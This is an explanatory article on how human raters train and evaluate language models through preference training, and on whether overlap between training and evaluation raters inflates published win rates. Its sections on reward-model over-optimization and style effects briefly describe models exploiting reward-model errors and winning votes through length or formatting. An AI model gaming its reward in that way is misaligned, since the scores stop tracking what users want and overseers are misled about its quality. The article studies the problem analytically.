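# Overlap between the people who train language models with preferences and the people who evaluate them

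## How human raters train language models and judge them

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that predict text, which their developers have trained further to answer people usefully. During development, people compare a model's responses, and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer. Once the model is finished, researchers ask people to compare its output with that of a rival model or a human writer, and they publish how often the model won. The people whose choices or example answers go into training are *training raters*, and the people whose judgments a study reports as its result are *evaluation raters*. Papers use "annotators", "labelers" and "crowdworkers" for either group. Overlap between the groups matters because a model trained on its training raters' preferences may have an advantage when similar people judge it.

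### Preference training

A developer starts with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage. A base model may continue a question with more questions, since many web pages do. Developers usually correct part of this by training the model on example answers that people write. They typically follow this with preference training, which adjusts the model to produce responses like those raters chose over alternatives. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses example answers, then comparisons, then reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied this sequence to InstructGPT.

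*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its comparisons. At each turn of a conversation, a worker typed a request, saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that response. The interface also recorded how strongly the worker preferred the chosen response. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Other developers ask raters to rank several responses at once, which yields more data per prompt because a ranking of four responses contains six pairs.

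Developers ask raters to compare responses because, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Scores on a scale are also hard to compare across raters, because one rater's four out of five may be another's three. However, a comparison shows only which response the rater preferred, not how good either one is, and both may be wrong.

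Raters can compare only a small fraction of the responses a model might give. To extend their judgments to the rest, the developer fits a *reward model*, which gives a response a number predicting how much the training raters would like it. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs this single number. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

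P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of responses A and B, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. Suppose A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.7. For this difference of 0.5, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 62% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Rewards of 11.2 and 10.7 would also give 62%, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

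To fit the reward model, the developer computes the probability that the current rewards assign to the rater's actual choice in each recorded comparison, then changes the model's parameters to raise it. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, which in the example is 0.47 if the rater chose A and 0.97 if the rater chose B, so choices that the model predicts badly change the parameters more. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can estimate what its raters generally prefer, including among responses that no rater has seen.

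In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No human rater takes part in this step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those the raters compared.

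Bai and colleagues tested how long a language model can be trained before it starts to exploit its reward model's errors. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained language models against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Both halves came from the same group of workers, so the gap reflects errors peculiar to one reward model. Any taste the workers shared would appear in both halves, so this test could not detect it.

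Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on choices between responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It makes each chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF.

Developers now get preference data from AI models as well as from people. In mathematics, a program can also pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public.

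### Win rates and Elo scores

To test a finished model on open-ended tasks, researchers often use blind pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two texts without knowing who or what wrote them and picks the better one. The largest public example is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can keep chatting until one answer stands out, and then votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. The public ranking excludes votes from visitors who already knew the names when they voted, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

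The simplest result of such a test is a *win rate*, the share of pairwise comparisons in which raters choose a given model's or writer's text. The win rate depends on how researchers count ties. If a model wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20, its win rate is 62.5% when they drop the ties and 60% when they count each tie as half a win. Small samples are a bigger problem. A win rate of 62% from 100 independent votes has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way.

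A win rate also depends on the opponent, so it cannot by itself rank many models. For that, researchers borrow the Elo system from chess, which gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between ratings. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post with which a research group of that name launched the site, adopted it for models:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

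R(A) and R(B) are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% win rate, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. At launch, LMSYS updated the ratings as results came in. It later switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, which Chiang and colleagues consider better for statistical estimation.

The same formula therefore turns raters' choices into rewards during training and voters' choices into a ranking afterward, apart from the units. Bai and colleagues convert a reward difference to Elo points by multiplying it by 174. The gap of 0.5 in the earlier example becomes 87 points, which again predicts a 62% win rate. They call win rates, Elo scores and reward-model scores conceptually "interchangeable". That is true mathematically, but the measured scores can disagree because a reward model's score estimates what the training raters would choose, while an Elo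 score summarizes what the evaluation raters did choose.

Relative choices also hold steadier over time than verdicts on whether an answer is good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The rise also appeared among the same voters, tracked by network address, so newcomers with higher standards cannot explain all of it. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. "Acceptable" labels from 2023 and 2024 are therefore on different scales, but choices between two answers are still comparable. However, Arena's voters are a single population, and their steady choices are not evidence that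 other people would choose the same way.

### Agreement between raters

The *agreement rate* is how often two raters, or two groups of raters, choose the same response. It can mislead because raters who guess also agree some of the time. Two raters who choose between two responses at random agree half the time. If both instead pick the left-hand response 80% of the time, whatever it contains, they agree on 68% of pairs.

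Statisticians correct for the agreement that raters would reach by chance. The most common correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026) describes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Two raters who agree on 75% of pairs have a kappa of 0.5 if they would agree on 50% by chance, but only about 0.22 if they would agree on 68% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

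In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. They agreed with one another on 56.0% of pairs, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.118. An AI judge matched the humans' majority vote 72.0% of the time. A majority vote averages out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than a single rater's choice. The two percentages therefore don't show that the AI judge was far more reliable than a person.

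Raters can disagree because their choices are noisy or because their tastes differ, and a win rate does not distinguish the two. Suppose raters choose response A over response B 62% of the time. Every rater might waver and have a 62% chance of picking A, or 62% of raters might reliably like A's style while the other 38% reliably dislike it. If each rater votes once, the recorded choices look alike, and a reward model fitted to them will produce the same rewards. If everyone wavers in the same way, a new group of raters will also choose A about 62% of the time. If tastes are fixed, the new result depends on how many of the new raters like A's style, and it could be 80% or 40%.

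### Where raters come from

A study's *rater pool* is the population from which it recruits raters, and it depends on the platform or vendor, the country, the screening and the expertise required. For years the standard source was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd platform where employers posted small paid tasks for approved workers. Kauffman (2026), a former worker there, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it opened in 2005 and once had more than 500,000 registered workers, whose tasks ranged from surveys to AI training. Amazon set September 30, 2026 as its closing date, so researchers can no longer recruit new raters from the platform used for many earlier results. Prolific, another crowd platform, is popular with academic researchers, who can filter participants by traits such as country or first language.

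Freelance sites such as Upwork let a developer hire individuals by the hour. Bai and colleagues used both Upwork and Mechanical Turk, and found that hourly pay made it easier to encourage high-quality work, while Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. Larger developers buy data from vendors such as Scale AI, which recruit and manage the raters. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed written instructions, and the vendor then delivers data in weekly batches. A small contract might last six weeks and cost about $500,000. Professional workforces like these now produce the datasets for the most popular models.

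Some tasks need hired experts, such as programmers to judge code or published authors to judge fiction. Other judgments come from users nobody recruited. Arena takes votes from any visitor, and ChatGPT has shown some users two answers and asked which they preferred. Lambert notes that companies may use such choices to train later models or only to compare existing ones.

The reward used in training and the win rate used in evaluation both come from people's choices, so both depend on who those people are. Training raters and evaluation raters may come from the same platform, pass the same screening and follow similar instructions. A model that wins under those conditions may write better, or it may have learned what people in that pool like. It is unclear how much of its win rate would remain if other people judged it.

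## What it means for training raters and evaluation raters to overlap

Two groups of raters overlap when something they share leads them to make similar choices. They may include the same people, come from the same pool, follow the same instructions or simply like the same sort of writing. Any one of these can occur without the others, and each needs its own evidence. A list of workers can show whether the same people were in both groups, but only the raters' choices can show whether two otherwise unconnected groups share a taste.

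### Four kinds of overlap

In the simplest kind of overlap, the same individuals supply the training data and judge the finished model. Evidence that reusing people can inflate results predates chat models. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) examined language-understanding datasets whose questions were written by crowdworkers. The researchers removed all the questions by certain workers from the training data, then tested the models on those questions. The models had partly learned how particular people wrote, so accuracy on one dataset, OpenBookQA, was up to 23 points lower than with a random split, which puts questions by the same workers in both training and testing.

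*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder case. It used ratings that 1,500 people gave chatbot responses in 2023 to train Meta's Llama model in two ways. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a separate adjustment for each person. Two years later, 530 of the same people compared both with the original Llama and with a Llama model that received only a written description of them. From the first responses, they picked the personalized version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the one with the description 17.7%. The overlap is nominally complete, since every evaluator had also supplied training ratings. However, most of the gain came from the pooled ratings, in which each person was one of 1,500 contributors, and the further gain from a person's own ratings was barely detectable. A rater's own taste probably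 matters much more when a few dozen people supply all the data.

Training and evaluation raters overlap by pool when they are different people recruited from the same source. *Held-out raters* are evaluation raters who supplied no training data for the model they judge. If they prefer a model, it has learned more than the quirks of its individual training raters, but it may still have learned preferences common in the pool those raters came from. The boundary of a pool can be unclear. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired held-out raters through the same vendors as the training raters but did not give them the screening test. Whether the two groups count as one pool depends on whether raters' preferences vary more with the vendor or with the screening.

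Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could change which responses raters reward. Independent fluctuations in raters' judgments would average out over many comparisons, but a lasting shift in one direction would not. New raters working under the same conditions would presumably shift the same way, so evaluating with a held-out group would not expose the problem. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but does not measure such a shift.

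Pools of raters that share no people, vendor or country can still overlap in their instructions, because a developer may give them all the same rating guide. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks and found that workers copied patterns from the example questions in their instructions. Those patterns became common in the data, which made models look better than they were. These workers wrote questions rather than choosing between responses, but a guide that tells raters to reward a certain tone could have a similar effect.

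Overlap is harder to judge when the two groups' instructions match only in part. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. These priorities will usually favor the same response to an ordinary request, such as one for a summary, but may favor opposite responses to a dangerous request, so the overlap depends on the prompt. Hiring can also make raters' preferences more like the researchers'. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that OpenAI tended to turn away candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Two groups of raters hired this way will resemble each other even if their written instructions differ.

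Training and evaluation raters overlap in taste when they like the same things, even if the people, pools and instructions all differ. This overlap is usually a matter of degree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts who had judged the same pairs of responses. On pairs where the raters within each group were unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet replacing one group with the other typically moved a model's win rate by only about two points, and the ranking of the six models stayed the same. The groups' tastes were similar enough to produce the same ranking of six models that were mostly well apart, but too different for one group to stand in for the other on a single pair.

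### Leakage, over-optimization and shared biases

Three other problems can also make a win rate misleading, and they need different remedies.

Test leakage occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in the training data, so that a model can score well from memory. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base model. Two of the agents found benchmark questions in their training data and removed them, one deleting more than 200,000 rows. Overlap is a separate problem that concerns who judges the answers, so a study can fix either problem without fixing the other. OpenAI split InstructGPT's prompts by customer, so that no test prompt came from a customer in the training data, but this did not affect who judged the answers. Researchers cannot tell which problem is present from a judge's agreement with a model. *A Statistical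 Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes this point about AI judges, which may agree with a model because both reasoned well, saw the same leaked benchmark or went through similar training.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward. It summarizes an earlier experiment in which a fixed reward model stood in for human raters. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the true reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the distance and then fell. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model does get better at earning a high score, but the score stops tracking what users want.

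A model that learns the taste of the people who supplied its training data wins more often with them, but over-optimization lowers its win rate even with those people. The win rate may rise and then fall as training continues, so a researcher who tests the model only after the decline has begun could miss its earlier advantage.

Shared biases are preferences that nearly all raters have. The best documented is a preference for longer answers. In RSI Arena, visitors compared the trained models blind, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 French-language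 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs, and found that voters there also tended to pick longer answers and answers with more bold text. If all raters like length equally, a wordy model wins more often than its quality deserves, whichever pool of raters judges it.

Rater pools can still differ in how much they like a feature. Huang and colleagues estimated how strongly list items swayed voters, after adjusting for model strength. Their estimates were 0.29 and 0.22 in two rounds of voting on RSI Arena, compared with the 0.03 that Arena published in 2024. Some of the RSI Arena votes came from visitors to a conference on language models, who may like lists more than the public does. The questions and models also differed, so the gap may not come from a difference in taste. If it does, only the conference-goers' extra liking for lists could favor a model that had learned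 from them, because the rest is a bias that everyone shares.

### Three premises and a conclusion

The worry about overlap comes down to an argument with three premises.

1. The evaluation raters resemble the training raters in at least one of the four ways.
2. Preference training moves a model toward its training raters' taste, as well as toward better responses.
3. Other raters do not share that taste.

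When the same pool supplies both training and evaluation raters, part of the model's measured win rate is a *pool effect*, the extra win rate it gets from raters drawn from that pool compared with raters from another pool.

Overlap inflates a model's published win rate only if three conditions hold. The evaluation raters must resemble the training raters, because otherwise the win rate does not benefit from any peculiar taste the model may have learned. Training must teach the model the training raters' taste, not only make its responses better. Other people must not share that taste, because otherwise the model will win just as often with them.

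The first premise is a claim about a particular study, so records can refute it if they show that the evaluation raters came from a different pool than the training raters, followed different instructions, and made different choices on the same pairs. If a study does not describe its raters, the premise remains unsettled.

The second premise would be false if models trained on different pools of raters wrote alike, or if their differences were unrelated to what their own raters preferred. A rise in win rate after training does not establish the premise, because a model that had simply improved would also win more often.

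To refute the third claim, researchers would have to give the same texts to pools of raters that differ in country, training and instructions, and get the same win rate from every pool. To support it, they would have to find differences between the pools that are larger than individual raters' inconsistency would produce.

When the evaluation raters resemble the training raters, a model's win is evidence only about the preferences of people like them. This is true even if pleasing raters is the whole point of preference training, as a developer may object.

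### Quality and taste in one win rate

The argument can be put in a formula. Suppose raters compare a model's text with a human writer's text:

log-odds of a win for the model = q + w × s

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. It is 0 at a win rate of 50%, positive above that and negative below. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equals the difference between the two rewards, which the formula splits into two parts. The *quality difference*, q, is the part of the model's advantage that every rater would credit. The *style difference*, s, is how much more of some feature the model's text has, such as headings or a cheerful tone. The *taste weight*, w, is how much a given pool of raters likes that feature.

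Let the model's text be worse than the human's, with a quality difference of −0.4, and let the style difference be 1. The win rate then depends on who is judging:

| Raters' taste weight | Log-odds of a win | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 0 | −0.4 | 40% |

Given the same two texts, raters who strongly like the style clearly prefer the worse one, while raters who are indifferent to the style prefer the human-written one.

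Raters in real pools have different weights, which changes the figures a little. If half the raters have a weight of 2 and half have a weight of 0, the first half choose the model 83% of the time and the second half 40%. The combined win rate is 62%, rather than the 65% it would be if every rater had the average weight of 1.

Now suppose that a researcher knows only that the model won 65% of its comparisons. The log-odds is 0.6, which could mean a quality difference of −0.4 and a taste weight of 1, or a quality difference of 0.6 and no taste for the style. More votes from the same pool would reduce the uncertainty around 65% but wouldn't show which explanation is right. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, explains that if a feature is fixed for each competitor, the estimate of the competitor's strength includes the feature's effect unless the statistician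 adds further constraints. Style is such a feature for a model that always writes in the same style.

Arena and similar sites partly avoid the problem because a model's style varies from one answer to the next. If the same model sometimes writes long answers and sometimes short ones, the votes show how much length matters. Arena's style control method adds features such as length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the goal as estimating what people would prefer if every model had the same style. Huang and colleagues used style control in RSI Arena, where NVIDIA's own chat model scored 1,182 and the best agent-trained model scored 1,161. After controlling for length, headers, lists and bold text, the two were level at 1,094 and 1,095.

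However, Zilinskas and colleagues warn that the strength left after style control is not "pure skill", because it still reflects every feature the researchers did not count. The adjustment can also remove real quality, since a longer answer may be more complete. In their French data, the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new order measured ability any better. The adjustment also relies on the preferences of the arena's own voters, so it cannot show how people outside the arena would vote.

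A second pool helps, but less than it seems to. Suppose pool A gives the model 65% and pool B gives the same texts 52%. The log-odds are 0.6 and 0.1. Subtracting one from the other cancels the quality difference, which is the same for both pools, and leaves 0.5, the difference between the two taste weights multiplied by the style difference. With a style difference of 1, each row of this table fits both win rates exactly:

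| Quality difference | Pool A's taste weight | Pool B's taste weight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the human text is better, and both pools like the model's style. In the middle row, the model's text is slightly better, and pool B is neutral about the style. In the bottom row, the model's text is much better, pool A is neutral about the style, and pool B dislikes it. The two win rates show only that pool A likes the style more than pool B does.

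Experts have tastes too, so making pool B a group of experts and treating their judgment as the true quality assumes the middle row. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in writing preferred human prose to that of prompted models, whereas general readers rated the models' prose higher for quality. The experts may have noticed faults that the others missed, or they may have disliked a style that the others enjoyed.

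### The two-by-two test

To measure a pool effect, researchers have to vary both the training raters and the evaluation raters. They would train one model on the choices of pool A and another on the choices of pool B, starting from the same base model and using the same method. Both pools would then compare each model's texts with the same human texts. The win rates below are invented:

| | Judged by pool A | Judged by pool B |
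|---|---|---|
| Trained on pool A | 64% | 54% |
| Trained on pool B | 55% | 63% |

The matched win rates, where the pool that trained a model also evaluates it, are 64% and 63%, averaging 63.5%. The mismatched win rates are 54% and 55%, averaging 54.5%. The pool effect is the difference between these averages, 9 points.

Showing an effect of matching requires the full table. Pool B may give the first model a lower win rate than pool A does (54% versus 64%) because pool B is harder on AI text in general, and pool A may prefer the first model to the second because the first is better. In the full table, each model and each pool appears once among the matched win rates and once among the mismatched ones, so a generally better model or a generally stricter pool shifts both averages by about the same amount.

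The taste formula shows what is left. Write w(A) and w(B) for the two pools' taste weights, and s(A) and s(B) for how far each model's style differs from the human texts. Add the two matched log-odds and subtract the two mismatched ones. The quality differences cancel, and the result is

(w(A) − w(B)) × (s(A) − s(B))

This is zero if the pools have the same taste, in which case the third premise is false for those pools, or if the models have the same style, in which case the second is false. A bias that both pools share to the same degree, such as a liking for length, also cancels. The test therefore measures only the advantage a model gets from being rated by the pool that trained it, and does not show how much of the remaining 54.5% comes from quality.

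With the invented win rates, the expression equals about 0.75. It is better for comparing studies than the difference in win rates, because that difference shrinks near 0% and 100%. The same shift that separates 63.5% from 54.5% would separate 95% from only about 93%. So a model that beats a weak opponent almost every time could show a pool effect of only two points even if it had learned a good deal of its raters' taste.

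The test also needs many comparisons. With 100 independent comparisons in each of the four cells, the margin of error on the pool effect is nearly 10 points either way, so an effect of 9 points could be due to chance. With 1,000 in each cell, the margin is about 3 points. Comparisons by the same rater are not independent, so a study with few raters needs more of them.

Both pools should judge the same texts. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) shows why in a study of three AI models that judged their own and one another's answers. The judges' scores averaged 84.4 on their own model's answers and 83.4 on the others', but one model's answers were the hardest for every judge, so the study compared the judges on each answer separately. Judges were then about as good at catching errors in their own model's answers as the other judges were, with a half-point difference that could easily be chance.

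The same table can test other kinds of overlap. If one pool works under two rating guides, with one model and one set of verdicts from each guide, the difference between matched and mismatched win rates measures the effect of the instructions. If the two groups are random halves of a single pool, the difference measures the effect of reusing the same individuals. PRISM-X came close to a test at the level of individuals, but its participants never judged a model adjusted to someone else, so it has no mismatched win rate.

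The closest existing test uses communities on Reddit, a discussion site whose members vote comments up or down. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) trained models on about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 communities and included the community's name with each pair. The models then answered questions twice, once with the right community's name and once with the name of a random community from the same subject area. GPT-4, told the right community, predicted which answer would get more votes there. It chose the answer written for the random community 41% of the time in politics, 48% in finance, and somewhere in between in the other subjects. A model can therefore learn tastes that separate one group from another, at least as GPT-4 understands those groups.

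Kumar and colleagues also used human raters, but could not recruit enough members of each community. They instead recruited similar people from Prolific, who predicted what the community would like rather than giving their own preferences. These raters favored the model that had information about the community over one that did not, by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. They never saw the answers written for the wrong community, so the human ratings cover only part of the table.

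## The same contractors as trainers and judges in early preference-training papers

The first premise of the argument about overlap is that evaluation raters resemble training raters. In the papers that established preference training for language models, from 2020 to 2022, they were largely the same people. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic hired small groups of contractors, trained models on the contractors' choices, and then asked the same groups whether the models had improved. The researchers described this arrangement openly, and OpenAI tested whether it mattered.

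### Summaries of Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers chose posts whose writers had included a short summary, so that each model summary could be compared with a human one. Contractors from Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, read a post and two summaries, then marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one was better. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgments, then trained the summarizer to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

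In the final evaluation, contractors preferred the smaller preference-trained model's summaries to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. For the larger preference-trained model, the figure was about 70%, or about 65% after the researchers adjusted for length.

Stiennon and colleagues credit these verdicts to "our labelers", the term they also use for the people whose choices trained the reward model. They kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest. They trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, so the final one's training data included 2,288 comparisons between the Reddit authors' summaries and those of earlier models trained with reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, the same workforce made the same kind of comparison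 for a newer model. Labelers agreed with one another about equally often in the training data (72%) and in the final evaluation (73%).

The researchers mention a "separate set of human evaluators" only for a side test, in which people judged small improvements that labelers had made to summaries. They do not list who rated what, so a few judges of the final summaries may have joined too late to contribute preference data for training, but any such judges came from the same workforce.

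When the same people label data throughout a long project, their standards may shift, which the researchers call "labeler drift". To monitor this, the researchers included comparisons between the Reddit authors' summaries and those of an unchanging model in most batches of work. The labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant, so their taste was stable, but the check could not show whether anyone else shared it.

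An earlier project had given the researchers reason to worry about this. In 2019, several of them trained summarizers in a similar way but supervised the labelers less. The labelers liked summaries that copied text from the post, and the model copied heavily. The labelers rated its summaries highly, while the researchers thought them fairly poor. This is the expected pattern when the same people train and judge a model, although the researchers' judgment also reflected their own tastes.

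For the 2020 project, the researchers brought the labelers' judgments closer to their own. During paid training, labelers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and only those who agreed with the researchers often enough stayed. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This largely removed the 2019 mismatch, but it also made the researchers' approval weaker as independent evidence, because they had selected and trained the labelers to judge as they did.

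The researchers also investigated one preference that looked like a mistake. When the task was to summarize news articles, labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the summary that came with the dataset. The researchers examined 143 comparisons and found 20 in which labelers scored the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of those 20, the dataset's summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The labelers had good reasons for these scores, so a surprising preference does not necessarily reflect peculiar taste.

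### InstructGPT

Two years later OpenAI extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The same team wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 more, and then carried out the main evaluations of the finished models. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each comparison.

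The contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, the base model OpenAI built it from, 85% of the time (±3 points). For a fairer comparison, the researchers also added a prefix to each GPT-3 prompt to steer the model toward following instructions. The contractors still preferred InstructGPT's responses 71% of the time.

Much of this advantage probably reflected a real difference in quality. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it often failed to attempt the task. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, such as summarizing, contractors found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. The same team made those judgments, but checking whether a fact appears in a text depends less on taste than choosing the better of two essays. InstructGPT also gave about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful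 language, as measured by an automatic detector that did not depend on the contractors' preferences.

Using the same team for training and evaluation can hide errors that the team makes consistently. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong. If contractors regularly misread a certain kind of request, the reward model would learn to reward answers to the misread version, and the same contractors would then prefer those answers in the evaluation.

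### The held-out labelers

Ouyang and colleagues used their held-out labelers to test whether InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of its own contractors. They had hired these labelers through the same vendors but without the screening test. Both groups compared each model's responses with those of a version of GPT-3 trained on the contractors' example answers but not on their rankings. The researchers ran the comparison separately on prompts that customers had submitted to early InstructGPT models and prompts they had submitted to GPT-3.

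The held-out labelers ranked the models much as the training labelers did and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Every version of InstructGPT remained far ahead of GPT-3. The researchers concluded that their models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers".

Training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and held-out labelers 77.3% of the time, so the held-out labelers, who were not screened, were at least as consistent as the training labelers, who were. However, both figures measure agreement only within a group. A direct test of shared taste would measure how often a held-out labeler and a training labeler pick the same response, since two groups can each be consistent and still prefer different responses.

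In a second check, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and tested how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They did this with each group left out in turn (five-fold cross-validation) and repeated the training with three random starting points. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of labelers left out of training, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were used in training.

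The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose comparisons they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by new labelers. Chance is 50%, so they kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance with new people. Labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a familiar labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

These checks rule out one explanation of InstructGPT's win rate, that the model had learned the quirks of 40 individuals. If it had, the held-out labelers would have liked it noticeably less, and the reward models would have been much worse at predicting the preferences of labelers outside their training data. The screening test is also an unlikely cause. OpenAI used it to choose training labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers, but the held-out labelers, who were not screened, ranked the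 models similarly.

Neither check could detect a preference shared by workers at both vendors. The cross-validation, like Anthropic's test with two halves of its data, drew every group from one workforce, so a preference common to the whole team would not show up. The held-out labelers came from outside the team but from the same labor market. If people who label data for a living tend to like thorough or cautious answers, for example, both groups would reward them, and the win rates would match. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much because their instructions told labelers to reward humility, but a labeler who also liked humility would not have counted the hedging as a fault.

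The choice of baseline also made the test less sensitive. The baseline had learned from example answers by the training contractors, so it probably already had some of their style. By the taste formula, if InstructGPT and the baseline wrote alike, even groups with quite different tastes would report similar win rates. GPT-3 had learned nothing from the contractors, but it lost so heavily that a moderate difference in taste would be hard to detect.

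The experiment covers one row of the two-by-two test, with one workforce training the model and two related groups judging it. The researchers had no model trained on the held-out labelers' choices, so they could not check whether each group would favor the model trained on its own choices. They present the experiment as preliminary and write that more work is needed on broader groups of users and on requests about which people disagree.

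### Anthropic's assistant

Bai and colleagues used an even more concentrated workforce to build Anthropic's early assistant. They first invited US workers with "master" status on Mechanical Turk, which Amazon gave to workers with strong records, to chat with their models. They then identified the most prolific workers, roughly 20 of whom had supplied about 80% of the data at that stage. The researchers reviewed how sophisticated and varied these workers' conversations were, and kept working with the ones they liked throughout the project. They vetted their Upwork workers in a similar way.

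Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not select workers for agreeing with its researchers. It mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. The researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor compared with OpenAI's projects.

Noisy choices, rather than different tastes, seem to explain much of the low agreement between workers and researchers. On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned only from the workers. If the workers' tastes had consistently differed from the researchers', the model should have learned that difference and disagreed with the researchers too. The sample was small, though, and the researchers suspected that it was unrepresentative.

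The same workers also evaluated the finished models in the same chat interface, where two models each supplied one response per turn. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores. Bai and colleagues write in a footnote that these comparisons are part of their training data, so a vote on which of two models was better could also help train a later one.

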